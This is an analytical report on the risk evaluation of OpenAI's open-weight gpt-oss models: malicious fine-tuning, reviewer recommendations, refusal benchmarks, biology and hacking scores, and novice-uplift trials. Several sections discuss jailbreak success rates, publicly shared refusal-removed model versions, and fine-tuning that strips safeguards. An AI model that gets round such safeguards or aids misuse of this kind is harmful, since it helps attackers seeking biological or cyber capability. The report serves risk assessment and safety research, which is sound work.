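Several changes directly affected the biology results. OpenAI added the protocol-debugging exercises to the training data and created TroubleshootingBench. It also replaced an outdated virology test with SecureBio's newer one. In the model card's appendix, OpenAI says it ran both the final 322-question version and the text-only questions, but the fine-tuning paper includes results only for the text-only questions.

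The most valuable change may have been a correction to ProtocolQA. METR had asked for extra checks on this test and reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. METR does not describe what was wrong, but OpenAI's appendix says it reran o3 with certain websites blocked, so o3 may previously have been able to look up the original procedures. A methodology review can't find such a fault by itself, but METR's recommendation led OpenAI to look more closely at the test that had it.

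METR also asked how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning, and which failures came from refusals rather than a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published separate results for the helpful-only model. Without them, the higher score on the Gryphon questions would have looked like an enormous gain in biological skill.

The reviewers also asked for plots showing how performance changed with more computing power during testing. OpenAI provided majority-voting results for biology and, for cybersecurity, the curve behind its estimate of 367 attempts. METR credits OpenAI only with the biology plot but counts the recommendation as adopted.

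OpenAI's answer about attackers with fewer resources was less satisfactory. METR had asked OpenAI to state what computing, expertise and data "low-resource actors" would have. OpenAI described a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and METR accepted this answer. That budget is far beyond most individuals' means, though it may be small compared with a government's. OpenAI also left estimates of the attack's cost for later, so the study provides little information about what someone with a few thousand dollars could do.

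METR had suggested training on material similar to ProtocolQA, presumably to find out how good the model could become at that kind of task. OpenAI wrote that it had tested such data "to confirm no harmful uplift", meaning no dangerous increase in ability. The experiment could still have found such an increase, but OpenAI's wording is unfortunate because it describes a search for the worst case as if the answer were already known.

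### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI does not name the reviewers who made the three urgent recommendations it declined. None of the three is among METR's six, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One recommendation was to use best-of-N sampling in every evaluation, which means having the model produce several answers or actions and choosing the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some such experiments and expected little benefit from repeating every test this way. In cybersecurity, it had found only a small gain. In biology, however, it reported only majority voting on a multiple-choice test, which is a different method. It did not report using best-of-N sampling on the written debugging questions, where gpt-oss was weakest and an improvement would have mattered most.

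The reviewer also recommended that OpenAI measure what attackers could achieve by asking a strong closed model every question it will answer and an open model the rest. The reviewer suggested a combined score that counts the closed model's refusals as zero. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, except on what it calls "Griffin", presumably the Gryphon test. The combined score would therefore be a poor measure of what an open model adds on truly malicious tasks.

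That is a reasonable answer for these tests. Wallace and colleagues also used the helpful-only o3 partly to represent an attacker who breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. But OpenAI never tested gpt-oss together with a stronger closed model, so the results don't show how useful gpt-oss would be to someone with access to both.

The third proposal was to remove ProtocolQA from the tests that inform the High rating, because it imperfectly covers the risk from real-world troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also judged that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of the release.

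### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

METR also focused on ProtocolQA, but it wanted OpenAI to strengthen the test and justify its use rather than drop it. ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so its result could determine the rating of a model near the High threshold.

Dropping ProtocolQA would therefore have weakened the case that o3 was below High, and with it the case for gpt-oss, which OpenAI was comparing with o3. METR notes that o3 also falls below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, so that test would have partly made up for the loss. Keeping ProtocolQA made the release easier for OpenAI to justify, but the decision was still sensible because only a small new test would otherwise have measured open-ended debugging.

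METR's count of three tests passed out of four also depends on which experts o3 is compared with. On Tacit Knowledge, o3 beat an individual expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts as a group, so it passed only two tests if the group score is the standard. On ProtocolQA, o3's score in the fine-tuning paper was about three questions short of the median expert but 16 short of the higher expert baseline. o3 was therefore either nearly at the threshold or comfortably below it, depending on which baseline OpenAI uses.

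For gpt-oss this choice matters less, because it fell well short of even the median expert on ProtocolQA.

### The dispute over unpublished thresholds

METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model High, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and to explain the reasons for those criteria. This is the only urgent recommendation that METR does not consider fully implemented.

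OpenAI explained that it kept ProtocolQA because the test measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. On the main question, it said that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework.

METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

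Preregistering a threshold means writing down, before running a test, what score will count as a pass. This stops researchers from changing the threshold after seeing the results. But outsiders can rely on it only if they, or someone they trust, can see what was written and when.

OpenAI's two answers are compatible because the Framework allows for both preset warning scores and a final judgement. However, OpenAI does not give the rule, or even the reasoning, for combining the results.

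OpenAI wrote that the fine-tuned gpt-oss model did not meet its thresholds on "complex protocol debugging tasks", which suggests that it may have met them on some other tests. OpenAI has published one threshold, for TroubleshootingBench, but has not said how many tests a model must pass or whether failing at debugging is enough to keep it below High. If it is enough, gpt-oss was clearly below High, but the case is less clear if strong results on other tests can make up for weak debugging.

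METR would ideally like developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognizes that this is difficult when developers add new tests, as OpenAI did here. As a compromise, it suggests that they update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss without much delay, since the reviewers had already agreed to keep its information confidential.

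### SecureBio's hands-on assessment

SecureBio commented on the method, and OpenAI engaged it to test gpt-oss on written benchmarks, long biological design problems and tasks in which the model works as an agent. SecureBio's staff also questioned the model themselves, a practice known as red-teaming.

According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an ordinary DeepSeek R1-0528 but was below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This is stronger evidence about the model itself than METR's review, because SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version and used a wider range of tasks than OpenAI's own biology tests did.

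On SecureBio's benchmarks, gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same on average, so the finding may mean that gpt-oss knew about as much as o3 but used that knowledge less reliably in longer tasks. That would fit its weakness at debugging. OpenAI has published no scores or transcripts from the design problems, the agent tasks or the red-teaming, and Wallace and colleagues report only the automated benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference between the models was or how often gpt-oss failed.

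Neither SecureBio nor Kang appears to have published a statement about gpt-oss, so readers have only OpenAI's summary. SecureBio does not mention the model in its review of its 2025 work. It did publish its own report on GPT-5.5 in 2026, and it now says that, where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes a report or statement alongside the developer's "to avoid our findings being taken out of context".

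### How independent were the reviewers?

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. Its discussion of the dispute over thresholds had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked METR to remove the reference.

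The edit concerned the point METR criticized most. Readers know that the draft and the published paper differed in some way relevant to the thresholds, but not how. OpenAI may simply have corrected or reworded a passage, or it may have removed useful information about how it rates models. But OpenAI approved a post that discloses the edit and criticizes the company for keeping its thresholds secret, so it did not use its power to block METR's main complaint.

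These conditions are standard for OpenAI. In November 2025, OpenAI said that assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also published sample contract terms, which require written approval before an assessor publishes. In one sample, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. METR might be able to describe the draft in the summer of 2027 if its agreement has a similar term.

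METR's later reports on OpenAI models include the same kind of notice. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. METR (2026) repeated this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Payment could also affect a reviewer's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or credit for its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, though OpenAI and other developers have given it free use of their models.

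SecureBio has closer commercial ties to the industry. It licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and runs evaluation projects for them. It is paid for some assessments but not others. SecureBio now discloses this in its public reports and does not let developers remove unfavourable results. Because it published no report on gpt-oss, it is unclear whether OpenAI paid for that work or what SecureBio was free to say about it. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of Kang's involvement either.

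## What have others found in the released weights?

METR and SecureBio saw what OpenAI chose to show them. Since the release, anyone has been able to download gpt-oss and test it without OpenAI's permission. Outsiders have measured how often the models refuse dangerous questions, run the larger model on biology and hacking tests, and searched the weights for traces of the training text. Where their biology tests overlap with OpenAI's, the scores are close. But nobody appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning or a measurement of the CBRN filters' effect.

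### How often the models refuse

The broadest evidence on refusals comes from SecureBio. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions written by specialists with doctorates to 52 models from ten developers. They think a model should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them: 249 about the knowledge most useful for causing a catastrophe, and 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse. They think it should answer the other 144, which are harmless. The team asked each question ten times, without giving the models tools or trying to trick them, and had three other models vote on whether each reply contained what the user wanted.

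| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest of the 52) | closed | 96.4 |
| o3 | closed | 73.1 |
| o4-mini | closed | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 37.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (lowest of the 52) | open | 5.6 |

The two gpt-oss models refused more often than any other open-weight model in the study, and they still answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions. They refused much less often than o3 and o4-mini. Filters on OpenAI's servers may explain part of that gap, since Marshall and colleagues counted a blocked reply as a refusal and a downloaded model has no such filter. Size may matter too, because GPT-5 mini refused no more often than gpt-oss-120b, while the full GPT-5 refused 73.4%.

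The voting models judged whether a reply contained the requested information, not whether that information was correct. So gpt-oss-120b did not necessarily give usable help with the 53% of requests it failed to refuse.

Hosted models can also change after release. When the team retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks, its refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points to 73.5%, and almost all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model. OpenAI can't add such a filter to other people's copies of gpt-oss.

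Even a perfect refusal rate would have protected few people, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in at least four of ten attempts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that closed models' safeguards are also of little practical use while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the American company's first open-weight model, gives gpt-oss-120b a higher score on the same questions: 61.3%, third among 13 open models. Reflection AI used different graders, including gpt-oss-120b itself. It also counted an empty reply as a refusal, whereas Marshall and colleagues graded the model's reasoning instead when they could recover it. The new graders probably didn't raise every model's score, because GLM-5.2 scored at most 35.9%, close to its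 earlier 33.4%. Something particular to gpt-oss seems to account for the 14-point increase, perhaps its empty replies or its grading of its own answers. By either team's figure, the model answered well over a third of the questions it should have refused.

Those rates are for plain questions. When testers use a jailbreak, the results depend heavily on which one they choose. CAISI reported in September 2025 that US models answered 8% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 94% for DeepSeek R1-0528. gpt-oss was one of four US models in that evaluation, but CAISI's summary gives no separate figure for it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes an NBC News jailbreak test in which the two gpt-oss models gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. CAISI's evaluation is the more careful kind, but the worse result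 matters more for judging a model's defences, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

Attackers who edit the weights don't need a jailbreak. People have publicly shared versions of gpt-oss that no longer refuse requests, as they have for most popular open models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counts over 6,000 models edited this way on the sharing site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024, including models other than gpt-oss. An automated tool can now make the edit in minutes, so removing refusals no longer requires much skill or the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used.

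Evidence of what people do with these models is anecdotal, because the models run on users' own machines. On one cybercrime forum, for example, a user recommended the tool to someone who wanted an AI model to make scam calls. gpt-oss itself has had a large audience. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model from late 2025, had fewer than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release as gpt-oss had at the same age.

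### Biology scores

The most useful independent scores come from Meta, which ran gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for its own Code World Model. Its tests included three from SecureBio. The released model scored 48.1% on HPCT (human pathogens) and 47.4% on MBCT (molecular biology), both within a percentage point of the 48.7% and 47.9% OpenAI had reported for its helpful-only version without a browser. On the text-only virology questions, it scored 40.7%, in the middle of the range on OpenAI's chart.

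This agreement supports two points for which readers previously had only OpenAI's word. The near-final checkpoint in the fine-tuning study seems to have been about as capable as the model people can download, and OpenAI does not seem to have started from an artificially low baseline. Refusals made little difference to Meta's results, since the model refused 0.6% of WMDP-Bio questions and 3% to 4% of questions on Meta's private tests.

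None of these findings tests OpenAI's worst-case estimate. Meta's scores on HPCT and MBCT are lower than the fine-tuned model's 53.6% and 48.8%, but Meta tested the ordinary model without malicious fine-tuning. Meta's margins of error on these tests, six to nine points, are also wider than the whole gain OpenAI got from fine-tuning.

Meta found gpt-oss better than other open models at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill OpenAI cared most about. On BioLP-Bench, a model has to identify the mistake that would ruin a protocol, without multiple-choice answers. gpt-oss scored 25.0%, and the next best of the four models scored 17.7%. OpenAI had found a similar lead on TroubleshootingBench, but that test has only 52 questions. Meta's result makes that lead less likely to be due to chance.

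Newer open models have scored above OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning. Reflection AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 60% on HPCT and 59.3% on MBCT without a browser. SecureBio has revised some of its tests since 2025, so the comparison with OpenAI's figures is approximate, but the revisions probably can't explain a ten-point gap on MBCT.

None of these tests shows whether a model helps a novice. Reflection AI ran a small trial to find out, giving 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan dangerous virus work on paper. Ten used Reflection AI's Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support a conclusion that strong, because it had no comparison group working without a model and one of the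 ten Kimi users made progress.

Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial that used models from mid-2025, which are closer to gpt-oss's generation. Novices attempted real virology-related laboratory work with or without a language model. The researchers found no statistically significant overall benefit, though there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. Most people in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow, which made any benefit hard to detect. The result gives some reason to doubt that high test scores translate into laboratory success, but the trial did not measure gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning.

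### Hacking scores

OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with any other open-weight model in cybersecurity. Meta partly filled that gap by giving each of four open models ten attempts at every challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt and only basic tools.

| Meta's hacking tests | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles solved, of 40 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
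| Private software-exploitation challenges solved, of 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines, % | 41.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 41.0 |

gpt-oss was not clearly the best hacker among them. Its lead on Cybench is a single puzzle, and it got less far than two of its rivals on the practice machines, which are the most like a real attack. The zero on complete break-ins is similar to OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss finished none of its simulated networks unaided, and it is arguably stronger, because Meta told the models which kinds of weakness were present and supplied the result of any step they failed.

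OpenAI reported that gpt-oss never refused its hacking tasks, but in several replies during Meta's tests, gpt-oss described a solution without attempting it. Meta called these replies possible "soft refusals" and thought they might help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest Cybench puzzles. If so, anti-refusal training could bring out some hacking ability that counting refusals would not reveal. The effect is probably small, since OpenAI's fine-tuned model gained very little on professional-level puzzles.

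### Does gpt-oss do worse on private tests?

The commenter on Greenblatt's post thought gpt-oss does worse than o4-mini on private tests. If so, its public biology scores may overstate the danger. Meta used both public and private tests, so its results allow a rough check.

| Biology or chemistry test | Access | gpt-oss-120b, % | Best of the other three models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | public | 86.3 | 86.4 |
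| WMDP-Chem | public | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| BioLP-Bench | public | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | private | 40.7 | 27.3 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | private | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | private | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Meta's knowledge test, one right answer | private | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| Meta's knowledge test, several right answers | private | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Meta's protocol test | private | 50.3 | 51.0 |

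The results are roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the commenter were right. gpt-oss matched or trailed the best rival on the two public WMDP tests but led on five of the six private ones, by as much as 13 points in virology. In OpenAI's comparison on SecureBio's private tests, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, which also counts against the commenter's claim.

The comparison models were not ideal, though, because two are programming models and Llama 4 Maverick does not reason at length before answering, which probably lowers its scores more on SecureBio's difficult questions than on WMDP. Meta also did not test o4-mini. The claim may still be right about other subjects, but in biology the private scores give little reason to think gpt-oss is weaker than it looks.

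Open models also commonly fall short on unfamiliar tests. CAISI, which fixed its set of tests in advance, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading US models on the benchmarks its developer reported but did worse on several others. Similarly, GLM-5.2's developer placed it between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on coding, but it scored well below an older version on a software test that CAISI had written.

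### Traces of the training data

Published weights can reveal something about the text a model was trained on. gpt-oss has a fixed list of about 200,000 tokens and stores a row of numbers for each. Training changes these rows, so an unusual row may be a clue to the training text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post from September 2025, used the rows to find odd tokens, many of them Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. The author then asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. The models recognized only some of them, and the author concluded that those phrases had been in their training text.

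The translations are better evidence than the size of the rows, because a model can hardly translate an arbitrary token that never appeared in context in its training data. A commenter objected that many things affect the size of a row, and that the author should have tested the method by experiment before relying on it.

Neither kind of evidence reveals much about filtering. The recognized phrases tended to appear more often on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where some of them are in lists of words for moderators to block. A model could have learned an obscene phrase from such a list without seeing an adult website. Similarly, if gpt-oss recognized a pathogen's name, that would show only that the name remained somewhere in the training data, perhaps in an encyclopedia, which a sensible CBRN filter would not remove.

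The WMDP-Bio score that Meta reported for gpt-oss is more relevant to the filters, although Meta did not present it that way. gpt-oss scored 86.3% with the answer options, about the same as Llama 4 Maverick. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on these questions without the options. If OpenAI's filters had been as thorough, gpt-oss would probably have scored noticeably lower.

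Several things confound the comparison. A model that reasons at length can eliminate wrong options, and the questions have been public since early 2024, so some may be in the training data. Llama's developer may have filtered its data too. OpenAI may also have targeted only documents that give practical help with weapons, rather than the background knowledge in WMDP-Bio. The score makes it unlikely that OpenAI removed hazardous biology broadly, but it can't show whether the filters removed a smaller set of more dangerous material.

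Ethayarajh, a researcher quoted in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), suggested that removing dangerous material from the training data could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognize malicious use. This is conjecture, and the BioTIER results don't obviously support it, since gpt-oss refused more than the other open models. But OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse, so its refusal rate doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

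### Why nobody has repeated OpenAI's experiments

Outside teams can't repeat the malicious fine-tuning exactly. Wallace and colleagues name the public question sets they used, but OpenAI has kept the training software and much of the other training data private. An outside team that got a lower score therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had overestimated the risk or had trained the model better.

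The tests are another obstacle. OpenAI has not released the questions for TroubleshootingBench or the two Gryphon tests. SecureBio controls access to its own tests and has changed some of them. World-Class Biology, for example, had 70 questions when OpenAI used it and 96 by 2026. Access to the fine-tuned weights would solve much of this problem, because researchers could run old and new tests on the same model. OpenAI withheld those weights for safety, and an outside team that succeeded in making a more dangerous gpt-oss would have to withhold its own for the same reason. A government institute may therefore have repeated the work without publishing it.

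OpenAI did not repeat the study for its gpt-oss-safeguard models either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That reasoning is sound, except that it carries over any error in the original estimate.

An outside team could still train gpt-oss with its own methods and ask SecureBio to score the result alongside the original model on the current tests. This would be less exact than another test of the released model, but more informative. A clearly larger gain than OpenAI's would show that OpenAI's worst-case estimate was too low. A smaller gain would prove much less, since the team might have trained the model less effectively.

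OpenAI published only the filtered gpt-oss, so an outsider who finds a gap in the model's knowledge can't tell whether the filters caused it, even with better access to the tests. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside several filtered ones, and copies saved late in training, so anyone can check how much their filters removed and how long the effect lasts.

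## Was OpenAI right to conclude that the release added little risk?

OpenAI was probably right that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open models in August 2025. It had weaker grounds for saying that gpt-oss stays below the High threshold in biology even after malicious fine-tuning, because that claim depends on its rating of o3. The argument for release has four steps:

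- After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss is no more capable than o3.
- o3 is below High, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High too.
- Other open models score nearly as well in biology.
- The release therefore adds little risk.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity because it saw a "plausible chance" of reaching High in those areas. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even with robust fine-tuning on OpenAI's own training software. OpenAI itself concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance open models in biology.

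Wallace and colleagues are a little more cautious. They write that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability and that the marginal risk is small, but they warn that their results are noisy.

Wallace and colleagues also changed the end of their abstract. In the 2025 version, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

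The new sentence makes a stronger claim because it is about harm, while the old one described a decision in which test scores were one factor. Harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how easily they can run it and what other obstacles they face, none of which the study measured. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by scores alone, and that models could also differ in ease of use or in how often they invent facts.

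The low hardware requirements of gpt-oss probably increase the risk it adds. The 120b model fits on a single data-centre processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need much more hardware. Someone with modest equipment might therefore gain from gpt-oss even if its rivals score just as well. However, gpt-oss may be less useful to an attacker if it often invents facts. One commenter on Greenblatt's post complained that it made things up at an "absurd" rate, though the reason they gave for thinking it posed "next to zero risk" was that it wasn't very capable.

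### Could a stronger attacker get further?

The test results support the comparison with o3 for the fine-tuning that OpenAI did. gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests and lower on most of OpenAI's. But the team had limited training data and basic software. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for what he called low or moderate effort, without much research into how to draw out a model's biological abilities.

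If OpenAI put too little effort into estimating worst-case misuse, that weakens its conclusion about the High threshold more than its comparison with other open models. Suppose better data and software would have added ten points to gpt-oss's biology scores. They would probably have raised Kimi K2's scores too, so the gap might have changed little. But the High threshold is fixed, and ten more points might have been enough for gpt-oss to cross it.

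Because OpenAI cannot recall the released weights, an attacker could also apply training methods from 2027 to a model from 2025. In practice, the attacker would do better to start from a newer open model, so the extra risk from gpt-oss should shrink over the years even if people learn to make it more capable.

### Was o3 really below High?

Scoring slightly below o3 offers little reassurance about gpt-oss if OpenAI was wrong to rate o3 below its High threshold. One researcher, Greenblatt, guessed in August 2025 that o3 had a 35% chance of meeting that threshold in retrospect, and gpt-oss a 25% chance. If gpt-oss can meet the threshold only when o3 does, as OpenAI's comparison implies, his figures give gpt-oss a 71% chance of meeting it if o3 does (25 divided by 35).

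Greenblatt was doubtful mainly because o3 beat expert virologists on VCT, which he considered the best public test, and because no public test ruled out substantial help to amateurs. OpenAI's main published evidence to the contrary was that o3 was weak at debugging protocols. OpenAI still has not published the thresholds behind its rating.

OpenAI had also been more cautious with ChatGPT agent, which it could withdraw. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High purely as a precaution. OpenAI could reply that it applied the same standard to both models, because it judged ChatGPT agent to be closer to the High threshold than o3, and gpt-oss to be further from it than o3. But an irreversible release calls for stronger evidence, and OpenAI does not describe setting a stricter standard for gpt-oss.

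### What happens when novices enter a laboratory?

OpenAI relied on proxy evaluations in biology. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had worked in a laboratory argued that such tests miss much of the skill involved, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, because it is physical and hard to write down. The commenter concluded that nobody really knew how much biological risk these models posed.

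If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, high scores on written tests exaggerate the danger. The largest public trial of this question was already under way when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and it is the source of the laboratory result that Marshall and colleagues describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. The rest had the internet but no language models.

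This design matches OpenAI's definition of High more closely than any of the company's own tests do, because it measured what novices achieved and the comparison group had roughly the tools available in 2021.

The language models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with them (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

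Participants had access to o3 and other models that were at least competitive with gpt-oss, so the trial is probably the best evidence that gpt-oss would not have given novices much practical help. But Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

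The trial also tested ordinary use by beginners. Nobody fine-tuned the models or built special software around them, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded a picture for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, citing OpenAI's study.

Novices did much better with language models when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

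A later analysis complicates the explanation that novices in the laboratory were held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which the contrast between the two studies might suggest. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the notebooks and chat records of trial participants who had language models, focusing on a task that required them to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining the pieces in the laboratory.

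Sixty people requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

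The models' bad advice was therefore part of the problem, and developers can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is still reassuring about gpt-oss as people might have used it in 2025, but much less so about newer open models.

Mak and other SecureBio scientists also dispute how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without language models learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than 7% completed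 the core tasks. A beginner may be able to learn each skill and still find the whole project very hard.

A large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

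Time would have been a bigger obstacle than money if OpenAI had wanted to run a trial like this before releasing gpt-oss. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the likely cost of the computing used to train gpt-oss, but the trial took four people more than a year. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on written tests in between, since a company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. As the author points out, this doesn't work for a release that nobody can reverse. A trial of an open model would therefore have to come before its release.

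### Why small additions can add up

OpenAI based its claim about other open models on an uneven comparison, but most of the unevenness made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. Whether a release adds little risk also depends on when the developer asks, which is a less obvious problem.

Compared with DeepSeek R1 alone, gpt-oss looked like a modest advance in biology. OpenAI's case became stronger when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, although gpt-oss was no less capable than before. A developer whose model would add too much risk today can therefore wait for a competitor to release a similar one.

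Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually raise capabilities to High or Critical without any single large advance. They say developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Suppose that a score of 60 on a hypothetical test corresponds to High and that the best open model scores 40. Suppose also that developers agree to publish a model only if it beats the best existing open model by at most four points.

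| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 47 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 54 | 4 | 14 |
| E | 57 | 3 | 17 |
| F | 61 | 4 | 21 |

Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but release F still crosses the threshold. Noisy tests make the problem worse. With a margin of error of several points, each developer could report that its model was not clearly better than the last one, and open models could gain 21 points without anyone announcing a definite increase.

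A limit on absolute risk would stop release F. OpenAI applied such a limit to gpt-oss, so the ratchet is a weak objection to its decision if it rated o3 correctly. But the limit restrains only developers who adopt it. Once someone publishes F, a model that scores 62 adds just one point. OpenAI's Framework also lets the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, after another developer has released a High model.

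Greenblatt made a similar point about gpt-oss. He thought OpenAI's tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biology. But he considered the total risk more relevant than this comparison to avoiding a race to the bottom.

Other developers have since used gpt-oss as part of their own baseline. Meta compared Code World Model with it, and Thinking Machines defended the release of Inkling partly by arguing that people could already download models that were as strong or stronger. Thinking Machines calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use. This is better than judging marginal risk by scores alone, but it still compares the new model with whatever others have already published.

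### The case for release

The most practical argument for releasing gpt-oss is that attackers could already download Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3 Thinking, so withholding gpt-oss would mainly have affected people with legitimate uses for it.

Open weights have considerable uses. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that they help academics study what happens inside AI models and let people run models on their own devices and adapt them for their own purposes. OpenAI also expected gpt-oss to be useful in global health, where cost and privacy can rule out a hosted service. A clinic can run it without sending patients' records to another company.

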